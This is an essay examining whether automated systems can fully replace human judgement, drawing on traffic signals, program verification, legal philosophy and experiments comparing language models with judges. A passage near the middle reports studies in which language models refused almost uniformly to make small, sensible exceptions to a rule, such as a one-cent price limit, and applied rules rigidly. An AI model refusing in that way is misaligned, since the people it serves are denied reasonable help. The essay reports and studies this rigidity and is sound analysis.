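# Can Automation Fully Replace Human Judgement If Every Model Simplifies Reality?

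## The argument and the terms it depends on

Much of the work that automation transfers from people to machines consists of decisions, such as when a traffic light should turn green, who should get a loan, and which patient a doctor should see first. A machine makes these decisions using a *model*, a representation of part of the world that keeps some details and omits others. Some critics argue that automation will always be limited because every model leaves something out, and sooner or later the missing part will matter and a person will have to step in. Others answer that people also rely on simplified pictures of the world, so a machine only needs better ones.

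Many traffic signals change only when a sensor, often a loop of wire under the road surface, registers a waiting vehicle. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025), a guide for traffic engineers, explains that metal above the loop gives rise to small electrical currents. These lower the loop's inductance (a measure of how the coil responds to a changing current), and the drop triggers a signal to the controller. A bicycle can produce a drop too, but someone has to choose how large a drop will count. At many junctions, according to NACTO's *Signal Detection and Actuation*, a design guide from an association of North American city transport departments, the setting matches the size or metallic mass of a car. When a cyclist stops at a red light at such a junction, the controller receives the same input as it would from an empty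 lane, so the light stays red.

The example comes from Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) and introduces most of the terms the wider argument needs. The controller's model records only whether there is a car in the lane. The *territory*, meaning the world itself, also contains a cyclist. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer turned philosopher, supplied the image in 1933 when he wrote that a map is not the territory it represents but is useful if its structure is similar. His popularisers later dropped the second point, as Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* recounts. The statistician George Box made the same two points in a line that SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces to a 1978 conference talk.

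The controller's model also leaves out the colour of a waiting car, but colour doesn't affect what the controller should do. An *edge case* arises only when a detail the model leaves out changes the right action. New edge cases can appear even when the model stays the same. For example, modern cars, especially electric ones, contain less steel than older cars, and the University of Minnesota's *Project explores alternative sensing technology to detect bikes, EVs* reports that loops work less well on them as a result.

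The cyclist has information that the controller lacks: she is there, the light has stayed red for several minutes and the cross street is clear. This is *local knowledge*, meaning knowledge of particular circumstances held by the people present in them. It lets her choose what to do next. The City of San Diego advises undetected riders to try a different loop, wait for a car to arrive or press the pedestrian button, and adds that some people have had success tilting the bicycle nearly flat over the wire.

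She might also ride through the red light, and that requires *judgement*, which means deciding what to do in a particular case, including whether the usual rule or model applies. Some laws allow cyclists to use it. *Laws of Minnesota for 2010 Ch. 232* (Minnesota Legislature, 2010) gives a cyclist charged with crossing on red a defence if she came to a complete stop, the light stayed red for "an unreasonable time", the signal had apparently malfunctioned or failed to detect her, and nobody was approaching closely enough to be an immediate hazard. Neither this law nor Pennsylvania's similar law of 2016 gives a number of minutes, and PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, simply encourages people to use common sense.

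### The omission argument

Generalised from the junction to automated decisions of every kind, the reasoning has five steps:

1. An automated system acts on a model.
2. Every model omits details of the territory.
3. In some cases an omitted detail decides what the right action is.
4. In those cases someone must know the detail and act on it.
5. Only a person can do that.

It would follow that automation can never fully replace human judgement. This is the *omission argument*.

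Step 1 is fairly safe, provided "model" covers assumptions that nobody wrote down as such. Surfing Complexity's *Model error*, an essay by a software engineer, gives an example that came to light in 2025. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg had emailed Donald Trump's election campaign about a story. Brian Hughes, then a Trump spokesman, pasted the email, including Goldberg's phone number in the signature, into a text message to Mike Waltz, who spoke for the campaign on national security and later became US national security adviser. Waltz's phone reportedly offered to update Hughes's contact card, and Goldberg's number was added to it. The mistake later led to Goldberg being added to a White House group chat. The feature relied on a simple model of how people text, which assumed that a phone number in a message belongs to the sender.

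Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a model can omit almost everything and still include everything relevant to the decision. A chess program doesn't represent the wood the pieces are made of, but the wood never affects which move is best. So step 3 is a claim about particular kinds of work, and it is much more plausible for open streets and hospital wards than for board games.

Between steps 2 and 3, it is also easy to slip from "for every model, there is some detail it omits" to the stronger claim that "there is some detail that every model omits". The junction example supports only the first claim. A loop set for cars misses bicycles, but engineers can retune it or install a camera. The camera will miss other things. San Diego's video detection, for example, picks up bicycles but cannot detect one without lights at night. When the University of Minnesota researchers compared the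 camera and radar systems most used in their state, none clearly outperformed the others in all weather. Even if engineers will always have more omissions to fix, it does not follow that there is any particular omission they cannot fix.

Step 4 is slightly too strong. A traffic signal on a fixed timer gives the cyclist a green light without any information about her, although it makes other people wait unnecessarily. A cautious default can sometimes substitute for knowledge. But defaults don't cover every case, and granting the step makes little difference to the argument.

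The conclusion depends on the remaining step, step 5, which the earlier steps do not support. Steps 1 to 4 require that *someone* know the missing detail, but they don't specify what sort of thing that someone has to be. If people also act on models that omit things, then steps 2 and 3 apply equally to people. Waltz was present when his phone made its suggestion, and he did not catch the error.

Let *M* be the set of cases that a given machine gets wrong, and *P* the set that the person in its place would get wrong. The first four steps show, at most, that *M* is never empty. To conclude that machines cannot fully replace people, one has to show that for every machine anyone could build, some case is in *M* but not in *P*. This is a comparison between machines and people, so examples of machines failing cannot establish it without evidence about people too.

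Alan Turing identified a closely related gap in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), also using a traffic light as his example. Suppose a fault makes the red and green lamps come on together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause difficulty later, and Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. He rejected the argument that men therefore are not machines. It held that a man with a complete set of rules for his conduct would be no better than a machine, and that no man has such rules. That premise makes a complete set of rules sufficient for being a machine, but the conclusion needs it to be necessary. Turing thought the argument confused "rules of conduct", precepts such as "stop at red" that a person can consciously follow, with "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a body. Something could be governed entirely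 by laws of behaviour and still have no rules of conduct for junctions.

The cyclist fits that description as well as anyone, because she copes without a complete rulebook. Engineers either could or could not build whatever enables her to cope, and step 5 asserts without argument that they could not.

### What "fully replace" can mean

People who argue about whether AI can "fully replace" human judgement often have different achievements in mind.

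One standard for full replacement is never making a mistake, which in the notation above means that *M* is empty. If its first four steps hold, the omission argument rules this out for any open-ended kind of work. But it also rules this out for people, and surgeons are allowed to operate even though they sometimes make mistakes.

Another standard is doing at least as well as people on average. A machine can meet it and still fail in cases that any passer-by would have got right, as long as it makes up for them elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police officer directing traffic makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an automatic signal makes 5, and that the officer would have avoided 3 of those 5. The signal makes a quarter as many mistakes, but a count may be the wrong measure because some mistakes are more serious than others. If one of the three is a fatal collision and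 the officer's 20 all cause short delays, most people would choose the officer.

A third standard, between those two in difficulty, requires the machine to do at least as well as people in every case, with no person to fall back on. The machine may still err, but only where people would too, so *M* has to lie wholly inside *P*. The signal in the example falls short by three cases. Meeting this standard is *full replacement* in the strict sense, which the omission argument is meant to rule out.

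The words "nobody in reserve" matter because it is easy to misjudge what a person in reserve contributes. Keeping the officer at the junction could in principle cut the signal's 5 mistakes to 2, if she were to *override* it (depart from what it recommends) in just the three cases where that would help. If she also overrides it four times when it was right, the total comes to 6, one more than the signal makes alone. So a case in which a person would have done better does not yet show that keeping a person there is worthwhile. The opposite mistake is to credit a system alone for a good record when people have been correcting its failures. Cyclists who press the pedestrian button, tilt their bicycles or report a faulty loop are all in reserve, and a signal that is tolerable with their help might not be tolerable without it.

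### Rule sets, learned models and agents

"Automated system" covers machines that differ a good deal in how they come to omit things and in what can be done about it.

The signal with a loop runs on a hand-written rule set that calls for a green light if the inductance drops by more than a set amount. Such a rule set is a *formal model*, which is a model written in explicit symbols, variables or rules that a machine can process. Anyone who reads the rules can see what they omit. This rule set has no variable for bicycles, and the signal will keep the same cyclist waiting every morning until an engineer adds one or changes the setting.

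Engineers make a *learned model* by fitting it to examples instead of writing rules by hand, and the result is stored in the system's parameters. Software trained on many labelled pictures of junctions might recognise a cargo bicycle or a unicycle that no engineer thought to describe. This matters because much of the omission argument's appeal comes from the observation that nobody could write a rule for everything, and nobody building a learned model tries to. The model still leaves things out. It tends to be weak on scenes that were rare among its examples, and those gaps are harder to find because there is no list of rules to inspect. Turing expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

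Both of these can remain unchanged once installed. An agent that can look, ask and revise its model is different. For example, a signal controller might receive a press of the pedestrian button while the loop reports an empty lane. It could then point a camera at the lane, ask the rider through a loudspeaker what is wrong, give a green light, and lower the loop's threshold for next time. This agent still acts on an incomplete model at each moment, so steps 1 and 2 hold, but its model may gain the missing information within minutes. Turing explained the apparent paradox of a machine that changes its own rules by separating the fixed rules that govern its learning from the rules that learning alters, which have "only an ephemeral validity".

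If such agents work well, the "someone" in step 4 could be the machine. How well they work depends a lot on whether anything prompts them to look for a problem. An undetected bicycle and an empty lane give the same reading, so an agent with only the loop would have no reason to suspect an error. It needs a second source of information that can contradict the first, or it needs to check regularly even when nothing seems wrong. It also needs time to ask, and its mistakes must be small enough to learn from.

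### The main positions

The positions differ mostly in what they put in place of the bare assertion at step 5.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) make the most sweeping argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, because the brain is a complex dynamic system of a kind that they think nobody can model in a form that runs on a computer. (This is Barry Smith, not the Smith of the traffic-light example.) Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they establish only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques. Other critics argue more modestly, without relying on mathematics, that judgement draws on things machines lack, such as a body, a stake in the outcome, or *tacit knowledge*, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

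Others think that people have no special access to reality, so a capable enough AI could take over any decision by having better models and better ways of correcting them. The extreme case they have in mind is a *superintelligent AI*, which would be far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks but still bound by physics.

Other positions depend less on what machines can be. One is that local knowledge is scattered among so many people, and goes out of date so fast, that no central system, however clever, could gather it in time. Another, based on track records, is that formulas do better than experts often enough that people should seldom override them, even in cases that look exceptional. Many who design and run safety-critical systems want a person in reserve because they expect unforeseen failures. Some hold that decisions about what people want belong to the people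 concerned, even if a machine could predict their choices perfectly.

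## Why every model leaves things out, and why rules need someone to apply them

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. An informal threat-assessment conference met at once and judged an attack very unlikely because international tension was fairly low, the warning system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not taken into account.

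Smith begins *The Limits of Correctness* with this episode. He wrote the paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. The United States was then planning a missile shield estimated to need at least ten million lines of code, and some proposed systems would have made launch decisions in seconds. Smith asked whether people could feel safer if someone proved such software correct. He concluded that they could not, and his reasons are among the best available for the middle steps of the omission argument, that every model omits details and that some of those details matter.

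### Smith's argument

A designer who wants a computer to administer a drug has to choose which facts about the patient to include in the model. The model might include weight, age, sex and an absorption rate calculated from them, but leave out the patient's taste in music. Smith thinks this kind of selection is unavoidable. He also thinks it is a good thing, because a mind or machine that ignored nothing would have too much to deal with to act. He thinks better engineering will change what models leave out, but every model will still leave something out.

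Features of the world that a model leaves out can still affect the result of an action based on that model. For example, a computer may calculate a dose for a simplified patient, but the real patient who gets the injection may have an allergy that the designer forgot to include.

Smith then turns to program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. A verifier works with a *specification*, which describes the result the program should produce, and the *program* itself, which lists the steps for producing it. For a milk company, the specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, and the program would list the turns to take. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But people write both texts in terms of the same simplified model, so in Smith's view the proof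 shows only that the program and specification agree. He wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

His smallest example is a program for factoring numbers. The specification is that, given a number *C*, the program must produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to rule out trivial answers. If the new specification adds that neither *A* nor *B* may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Requiring both to be whole numbers greater than 1 rules out that answer too, but then the program has nothing to return for 13. Each time, a person finds the problem by comparing the output with what was wanted, which nobody had fully written down.

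Household appliances are even harder to specify than arithmetic. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators from an outside supplier under a contract precise enough to guarantee a satisfactory product. The contract might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet these terms, and so could a refrigerator that weighs a ton or throws objects at whoever opens the door. The contract also excludes good refrigerators, because even these would fail the temperature requirement if a customer unplugged them or put a running toaster inside. To prevent that, the contract would have to describe proper use, which means modelling part of the kitchen as well. Ordinary contracts work because both sides fill such gaps with common sense.

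Engineers mostly find gaps like these by trying things out, and Smith agrees that people trust programs because they have worked for some time where they are used, with proof as a supplement. But nobody could try out a missile shield in a real nuclear war, and Smith denies that simulation could replace a real trial. A simulated attack contains only what its designers put into it. Designers who forgot the moon when they wrote the warning program would probably forget it again when they wrote the simulator, so the tests would not reveal the mistake. Simulation can therefore test whether a program behaves properly only on the assumption that its model is right.

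That seems correct for simulators written from the same assumptions as the program, but somewhat too strong in general, because engineers can also replay recordings. A few weeks of raw radar data from Thule would have included moonrises even if no one had thought of them. Recordings also have gaps, and no recording of a nuclear war exists.

Smith says explicitly that people and computers face the same limit, so the limit is not an argument for keeping people in charge. All reasoning works from partial models, so no reasoner can be sure of being right. He writes that we should be uneasy about a plan to let a computer decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and uneasy "for very similar reasons" about a plan to make a person decide it in the same few seconds. As a remedy, he suggests slowing the weapons down.

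He does think that societies handle the limit differently in people. Nobody asks whether a person is "correct". We ask whether someone is reliable, experienced and capable of good judgement, and armies punish soldiers who follow an order to murder civilians, because everyone understands that instructions are incomplete. Smith did not argue that a responsible machine was impossible in principle, only that the AI of 1985 was nowhere near it and that even a responsible machine would sometimes be wrong. (His 2019 book on reckoning and judgement says more about what he thinks machines lack.)

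The Thule episode supports step 5, the claim that only a person can supply the missing detail, less than it seems to. Smith doesn't suggest that the people at the conference had thought of the moon. They had a second model, of international politics, which contradicted the alarm. It was about as incomplete as the radar's model but left out different things, and they had time to compare the two. A machine with several independent sources of information and permission to wait could in principle do the same. Human intervention could also fail for mundane reasons. Smith notes that when people first recognised the moonrise problem, an attempt to override it failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

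### What a proof can still establish

Smith's conclusion about verification goes further than his premises allow, and computer scientists have objected to it on several grounds. One objection concerns his remark that abstraction does "violence" to its subject. A description can leave things out and still be accurate. "There is a car in the lane" is exactly true whatever the colour of the car. But Smith treats every description as if it were like a balsa model in a wind tunnel, whose size and weight differ from the aircraft's, so that engineers need some theory of how far the results carry over.

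Some programs have purely mathematical requirements. For example, once someone has correctly defined factoring, a proof that a program factors numbers also proves that it does what the user wanted. Smith partly concedes this when he calls the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics.

Engineers can also include the uncertain part in the statement they prove. For example, they can prove that either the hardware has failed or the output is right, or that the brakes will respond in a certain way if the crew follows the manual. Nobody can prove that the crew will follow the manual, but the assumption is now explicit, so someone can check it. People can also learn about the world without relying on the model, which is how they discovered that the Thule model lacked a moon. They can therefore sometimes compare the model with the world, and perhaps describe the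 relevant feature directly.

These objections refute the claim that no proof can ever show that a system does what its users intend, but they do not help much with the missile warning at Thule. "Launch only if the attack is real" is not a mathematical requirement, and no list of assumptions would have included the moon unless somebody had thought of it. Most of the decisions that supporters and critics of automation dispute, such as diagnoses, loans and verdicts, are more like the missile warning than the factoring program.

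### Software that AI writes

The gap between model and world has become a practical concern again because large language models (models trained to produce text, including computer code) now write software from requests in ordinary English. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) restates the problem for this situation, using a borrowed distinction between the world, where people have needs, and the machine that serves them. Someone has to translate a requirement in the language of the world into a specification in the language of the machine, and check that the translation is faithful.

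Shaw takes an example of how the translation can fail from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding a catalyst in response to temperature and pressure. The requirements told it to keep all "controlled variables" unchanged whenever there was a fault. One day it had only just opened the catalyst valve when it detected a fault. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean things like temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. The valve therefore stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program met the programmers' specification would still have succeeded.

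Shaw argues that when a language model goes straight from a request to running code, the developer skips the step where someone would check the translation. Even if the model produces a specification, someone still has to compare it with the need. Another worry is that much of what a good translation depends on, such as the reasons behind a design or expectations so obvious to the client that nobody mentions them, is rarely written down, so it rarely appears in training data. Shaw cites several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture in which AI tools worked backwards from existing code. The tools recovered most of the code's modules and dependencies but few of the abstractions that had led to them.

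Shaw proposes deciding, for each project, which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs, rather than requiring complete formal proof. Shaw also proposes recording every value with its source and credibility. An entry for a program's response time might then distinguish the time the client required from the time engineers measured.

Shaw concludes that automation suits tasks that are well understood and tedious, and that people should handle the rest. The reactor is an odd example to support this, since the engineers and the programmers were all people. Each group read an ambiguous phrase as its own trade would, and nobody asked "which variables?" A coding agent would avoid the accident if it asked that question, but would repeat it faster if it silently picked a reading. The point about unwritten reasons seems stronger to me than the point about translation, because where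 nobody recorded why a system works as it does, the only way to find out is to ask someone who remembers. So people are needed as informants, at least for a while, but not necessarily to make the decisions.

### Rules and the cases their authors did not foresee

A rule is also a kind of model, because it ties an action to a few features of a situation and ignores the rest. Philosophers wrote about the consequences of this long before computers existed.

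In book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. A sensible lawgiver therefore legislates for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. When an exception comes up, a judge should correct the law by deciding as the lawgiver would have if present and aware of the facts. Aristotle calls this correction *equity*. He says the need for it comes from the nature of practical affairs and is nobody's fault. He compares equity to the flexible lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

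Equity requires someone to know the case and understand the law's purpose. Aristotle assumed that this would be a human being. But his standard is what the lawgiver would have decided had they known the facts of the case. Judges are not the lawgiver, so they have to infer the answer from the law's text, history and purpose. The chapter doesn't show whether a machine could make the same inference.

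Kant described a more general difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Having a rule is different from recognising that a particular case falls under it. If we add a second rule that tells us when to apply the first, we then have to recognise that the case falls under the second rule, and so on without end. Minnesota's written exception to the rule about red lights, for example, gives a defence to cyclists whom a traffic signal fails to detect. It applies only after "an unreasonable time", so someone has to judge what is unreasonable. If the legislature wrote "three minutes" instead, someone would still have to decide whether a light that flickered green for half a second had stayed red throughout.

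Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them. He thought that examples sharpen judgement, and compared them to the frames children used when learning to walk.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the problem its best-known modern form, first in a lecture published in 1958 and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt, and he called this feature of rules *open texture*. Rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt entirely, because they too consist of general words. The legal philosopher Lon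 Fuller replied that even the core can be in doubt. If a group of patriots wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, the truck would certainly be a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the ban was meant to cover it.

Hart traced open texture to two sources. The first is ignorance of fact, since people who write rules in advance cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. Whoever applies the rule at the park gate, which might be an AI with a camera, does not have this problem because the toy car is in view. The second is what Hart called indeterminacy of aim. The people who wrote the ban wanted peace and quiet, but they never considered whether to give up a little of it for children with electric cars. Until the question came up, there was no decision on it to discover, and more information about toy cars would not produce one, so someone has to choose.

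Language models can at least imitate how people use the word "vehicle". In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) describe an experiment in which Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked a GPT model whether various objects, including bicycles and skateboards, counted as vehicles under a ban on vehicles in a park. The answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. This is evidence about what "vehicle" ordinarily means, but not about how quiet a park should be. Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that language models cannot eliminate the need for human judgement in constitutional law. According to the post *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024), using AI to interpret a constitution merely shifts the normative judgements elsewhere. Someone still chooses the model, the question and the instructions.

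### Whether training stops the regress

Kant's regress argument proves that nobody can apply every rule by consulting a further rule, so at some point people must respond to the case in front of them without one. Upbringing and practice dispose them to respond in one way rather than another.

Machines have dispositions too, and they can easily stop the regress. The controller at a junction responds when its threshold is met, without consulting a rule about how to apply it. Kant's blundering doctor lacks a way of stopping in the right place, and the traffic signal often does too. Engineers who try to find the right place by writing ever more rules run into Kant's problem, which is a serious objection to using hand-written rules as a substitute for judgement. Learned models acquire their dispositions from examples, more or less as Kant recommended for people, and they seem to face the regress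 in the same position as people.

Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, argued in 1982 that a disposition only determines what someone will do, not what they ought to do, so it cannot amount to following a rule correctly. Kripke was writing about people, so if this objection succeeds, it applies to people as well as machines. Afrouzi raises a different objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not on the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision requires. This could be a good reason not to let AI decide cases, but it is not a reason to expect worse rulings, since it grants that the AI's rulings might be accurate.

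Only experiments can show whether trained dispositions extend to odd cases as well as people's do. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared language models with people on decisions where following a policy strictly gives a poor result. In one scenario, a friend has set a price limit for flour, and the flour costs one cent more. People were fairly flexible about such small violations. The models, including several versions of Claude, refused almost uniformly, whether the violation was large or small, although Gemini models were somewhat more flexible than the others.

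*ContextAdapt* (2026) reports a much better result for exceptions that a profession has documented. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models kept to the default rule when a documented exception applied, and in 1.3% they invoked an exception whose conditions weren't met. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a documented exception is in effect part of a longer rule. The flour case is closer to what Aristotle had in mind, because nobody writes down that one cent doesn't matter. The models' rigidity in that case is also a product of training, which developers can change, so it is weak evidence about what any future machine could do.

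### Language models as judges

Courts are a harder test, because a judge often has to deal with a rule and a sympathetic litigant at the same time. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each had an hour to decide an appeal closely modelled on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether someone aids and abets a crime only if he directs his help specifically towards it.

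The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question, though a judge could perhaps treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended.

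Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, more than the model could take in, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Its decisions responded to precedent and not to sympathy. When precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges were some 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man, and precedent had no significant effect on them. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Spamann and Klöhn later tested 91 law students, who behaved much more like GPT-4o.

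In the abstract of their working paper *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge", meaning that it decides by legal rules and precedents alone. The label fits only partly, because the published estimates imply that GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in roughly three-quarters of the runs in which precedent favoured reversal. This broke no law, since the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but it suggests a bias towards leaving lower courts' decisions alone.

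Posner and Saran also tried to make the model behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it acknowledged the defendant's later good works and then dismissed them. It also stopped responding to precedent. When they asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 would in the other.

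War crimes appeals are unusual, so the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a car accident. It repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered severe injuries, with $750,000 in non-economic damages such as pain and suffering. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but no more than $250,000 under Kansas law as it then stood. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. A judge sitting in Wyoming had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A judge sitting in South Dakota had a looser standard, which was to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight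 versions.

GPT-5 gave the answer that the designers counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently applying the law of the parties' home state whatever the instructions. Testing it only in South Dakota would have made this habit look like perfect understanding of the law.

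Other tests give less reason for confidence. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes work by Carissa Chen, who put 100 questions of historical legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries and found the answers arbitrary and inconsistent over time. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) also calls experimental results in this area brittle. The results may differ partly because GPT-5 had a complete file with arguments from both sides and had to apply a doctrine that the file already explained.

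Some of the judges' departures from the law may have been legitimate uses of discretion rather than mistakes. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one permissible answer, since it lists several factors and the courts have left room for exceptions. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the designers' reading of the law required it in 46%, and they avoided it more under the loose standard than under the firm rule.

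Aristotle's test is whether the lawmakers, had they been present, would have wanted an exception. It helps to separate the two experiments from the cases that the omission argument needs, in which a rule fails because lawmakers overlooked something. The drafters of the war crimes statute would probably not have wanted to acquit an officer because he later joined a reconciliation commission. Joining might count towards a lighter sentence, but the question was his guilt, so it hardly seems a failure of equity that GPT-4o's decisions were unaffected by it. The damages cap is a closer call, because cutting a badly injured woman's award by two-thirds does seem unjust. But legislators who cap damages intend exactly that result, so a judge who avoids the cap is disagreeing with them, not supplying something they overlooked. The disagreement may be justified. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down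 the state's cap in 2019, after the experiment's judges had made their decisions, but it did so openly, on the ground that the cap violated the right to a jury trial.

So neither experiment contains a clear case in which the people who wrote the rule would have agreed that it should not apply. The experiments show that models can resist irrelevant pressure better than judges do, but not whether models can recognise a real exception. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to testing that. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, it compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a rule conflicted with justice. The human participants balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider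 sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

That looks like a failure of judgement, if judgement includes deciding whether the usual rule applies. But the failure was in particular models, and it partly reflects obedience, because whoever wrote the instructions had already chosen between law and justice. It also does not show that the humans struck a better balance. Researchers can compare bail rulings with what defendants later did, but they have no similar record for judging whether a damages award was just.

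Posner draws a cautious conclusion from his own results. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He also objected that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision. The same objection applies to the judges who never mentioned sympathy. For a case so close that it could go either way, he said he would want a human to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". His preference concerns who should have the authority to decide, and it does not depend on people being better at deciding.

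## What people are said to have that no machine could

The last step of the omission argument, that only a person can know the missing detail and act on it, requires some lasting difference between people and machines. Some philosophers and scientists point to the human body, others to the fact that people care what happens, and others to a kind of thought they believe no computer can carry out.

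### Dreyfus and the background of skill

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, when the university's AI laboratory was trying to make computers intelligent by giving them facts and rules. He became the best-known critic of artificial intelligence. Following Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that most human action is skilled coping and involves no reasoning from facts. Someone leaving a room, for example, goes through the door without first thinking "this is a door, and doors open".

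In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus recalls that Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought storing the facts was easy compared with knowing which of them mattered at a given moment.

One version of this difficulty is the *frame problem*, which Dreyfus illustrates with a classroom. When a teacher writes "open windows" on the board, the board changes but the windows do not. The teacher takes this for granted, but a program that reasons by logic from written facts cannot, so its programmer has to find a way to tell it everything that writing on a board leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this problem in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* considers it largely solved in its narrow, logical form. A programmer can,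 for instance, add a default rule that everything stays the same unless another rule specifies a change.

The wider problem is knowing which facts are relevant. When the classroom gets too warm, the windows become relevant but the chalk dust in the corners does not. Minsky suggested giving the program a description of each typical situation, such as a birthday party, listing the facts normally relevant to it. Dreyfus objected that the program would then need another description to recognise which situation it was in, and so on, as in Kant's regress of rules.

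Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because experience changes how things look to them, so they don't search a store of facts. A teacher in a stuffy room, for example, feels drawn to the window. Dreyfus thought people could recognize even very unusual factors this way. People betting on a race normally consider the horse's age, jockey and past results. But if they hear that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, they can see that this might decide the race.

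These arguments were against AI built from hand-written facts and rules, which is no longer mainly how engineers build it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) gives the example of Cook Ding, a butcher of Chinese legend famous for his knife work. No set of if-then rules could cover every combination of wrist angle, force and bone, and attempts to program robots with rules repeatedly met this problem. The breakthroughs came when robots learned by imitation and by trial and error. So a machine may be able to learn a skill that nobody can write down.

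In an essay from the 1980s, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart granted that neural networks avoid the mistake of assuming that every domain has a theory. They still worried about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases of the same type alike, but cases can be sorted into types in more than one way. For example, a puzzle that asks for the next number in a sequence has many possible answers, and people settle on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. The brothers concluded that a network could learn this sense from its own experience only if it had needs, desires and emotions like ours, and a body that could be injured.

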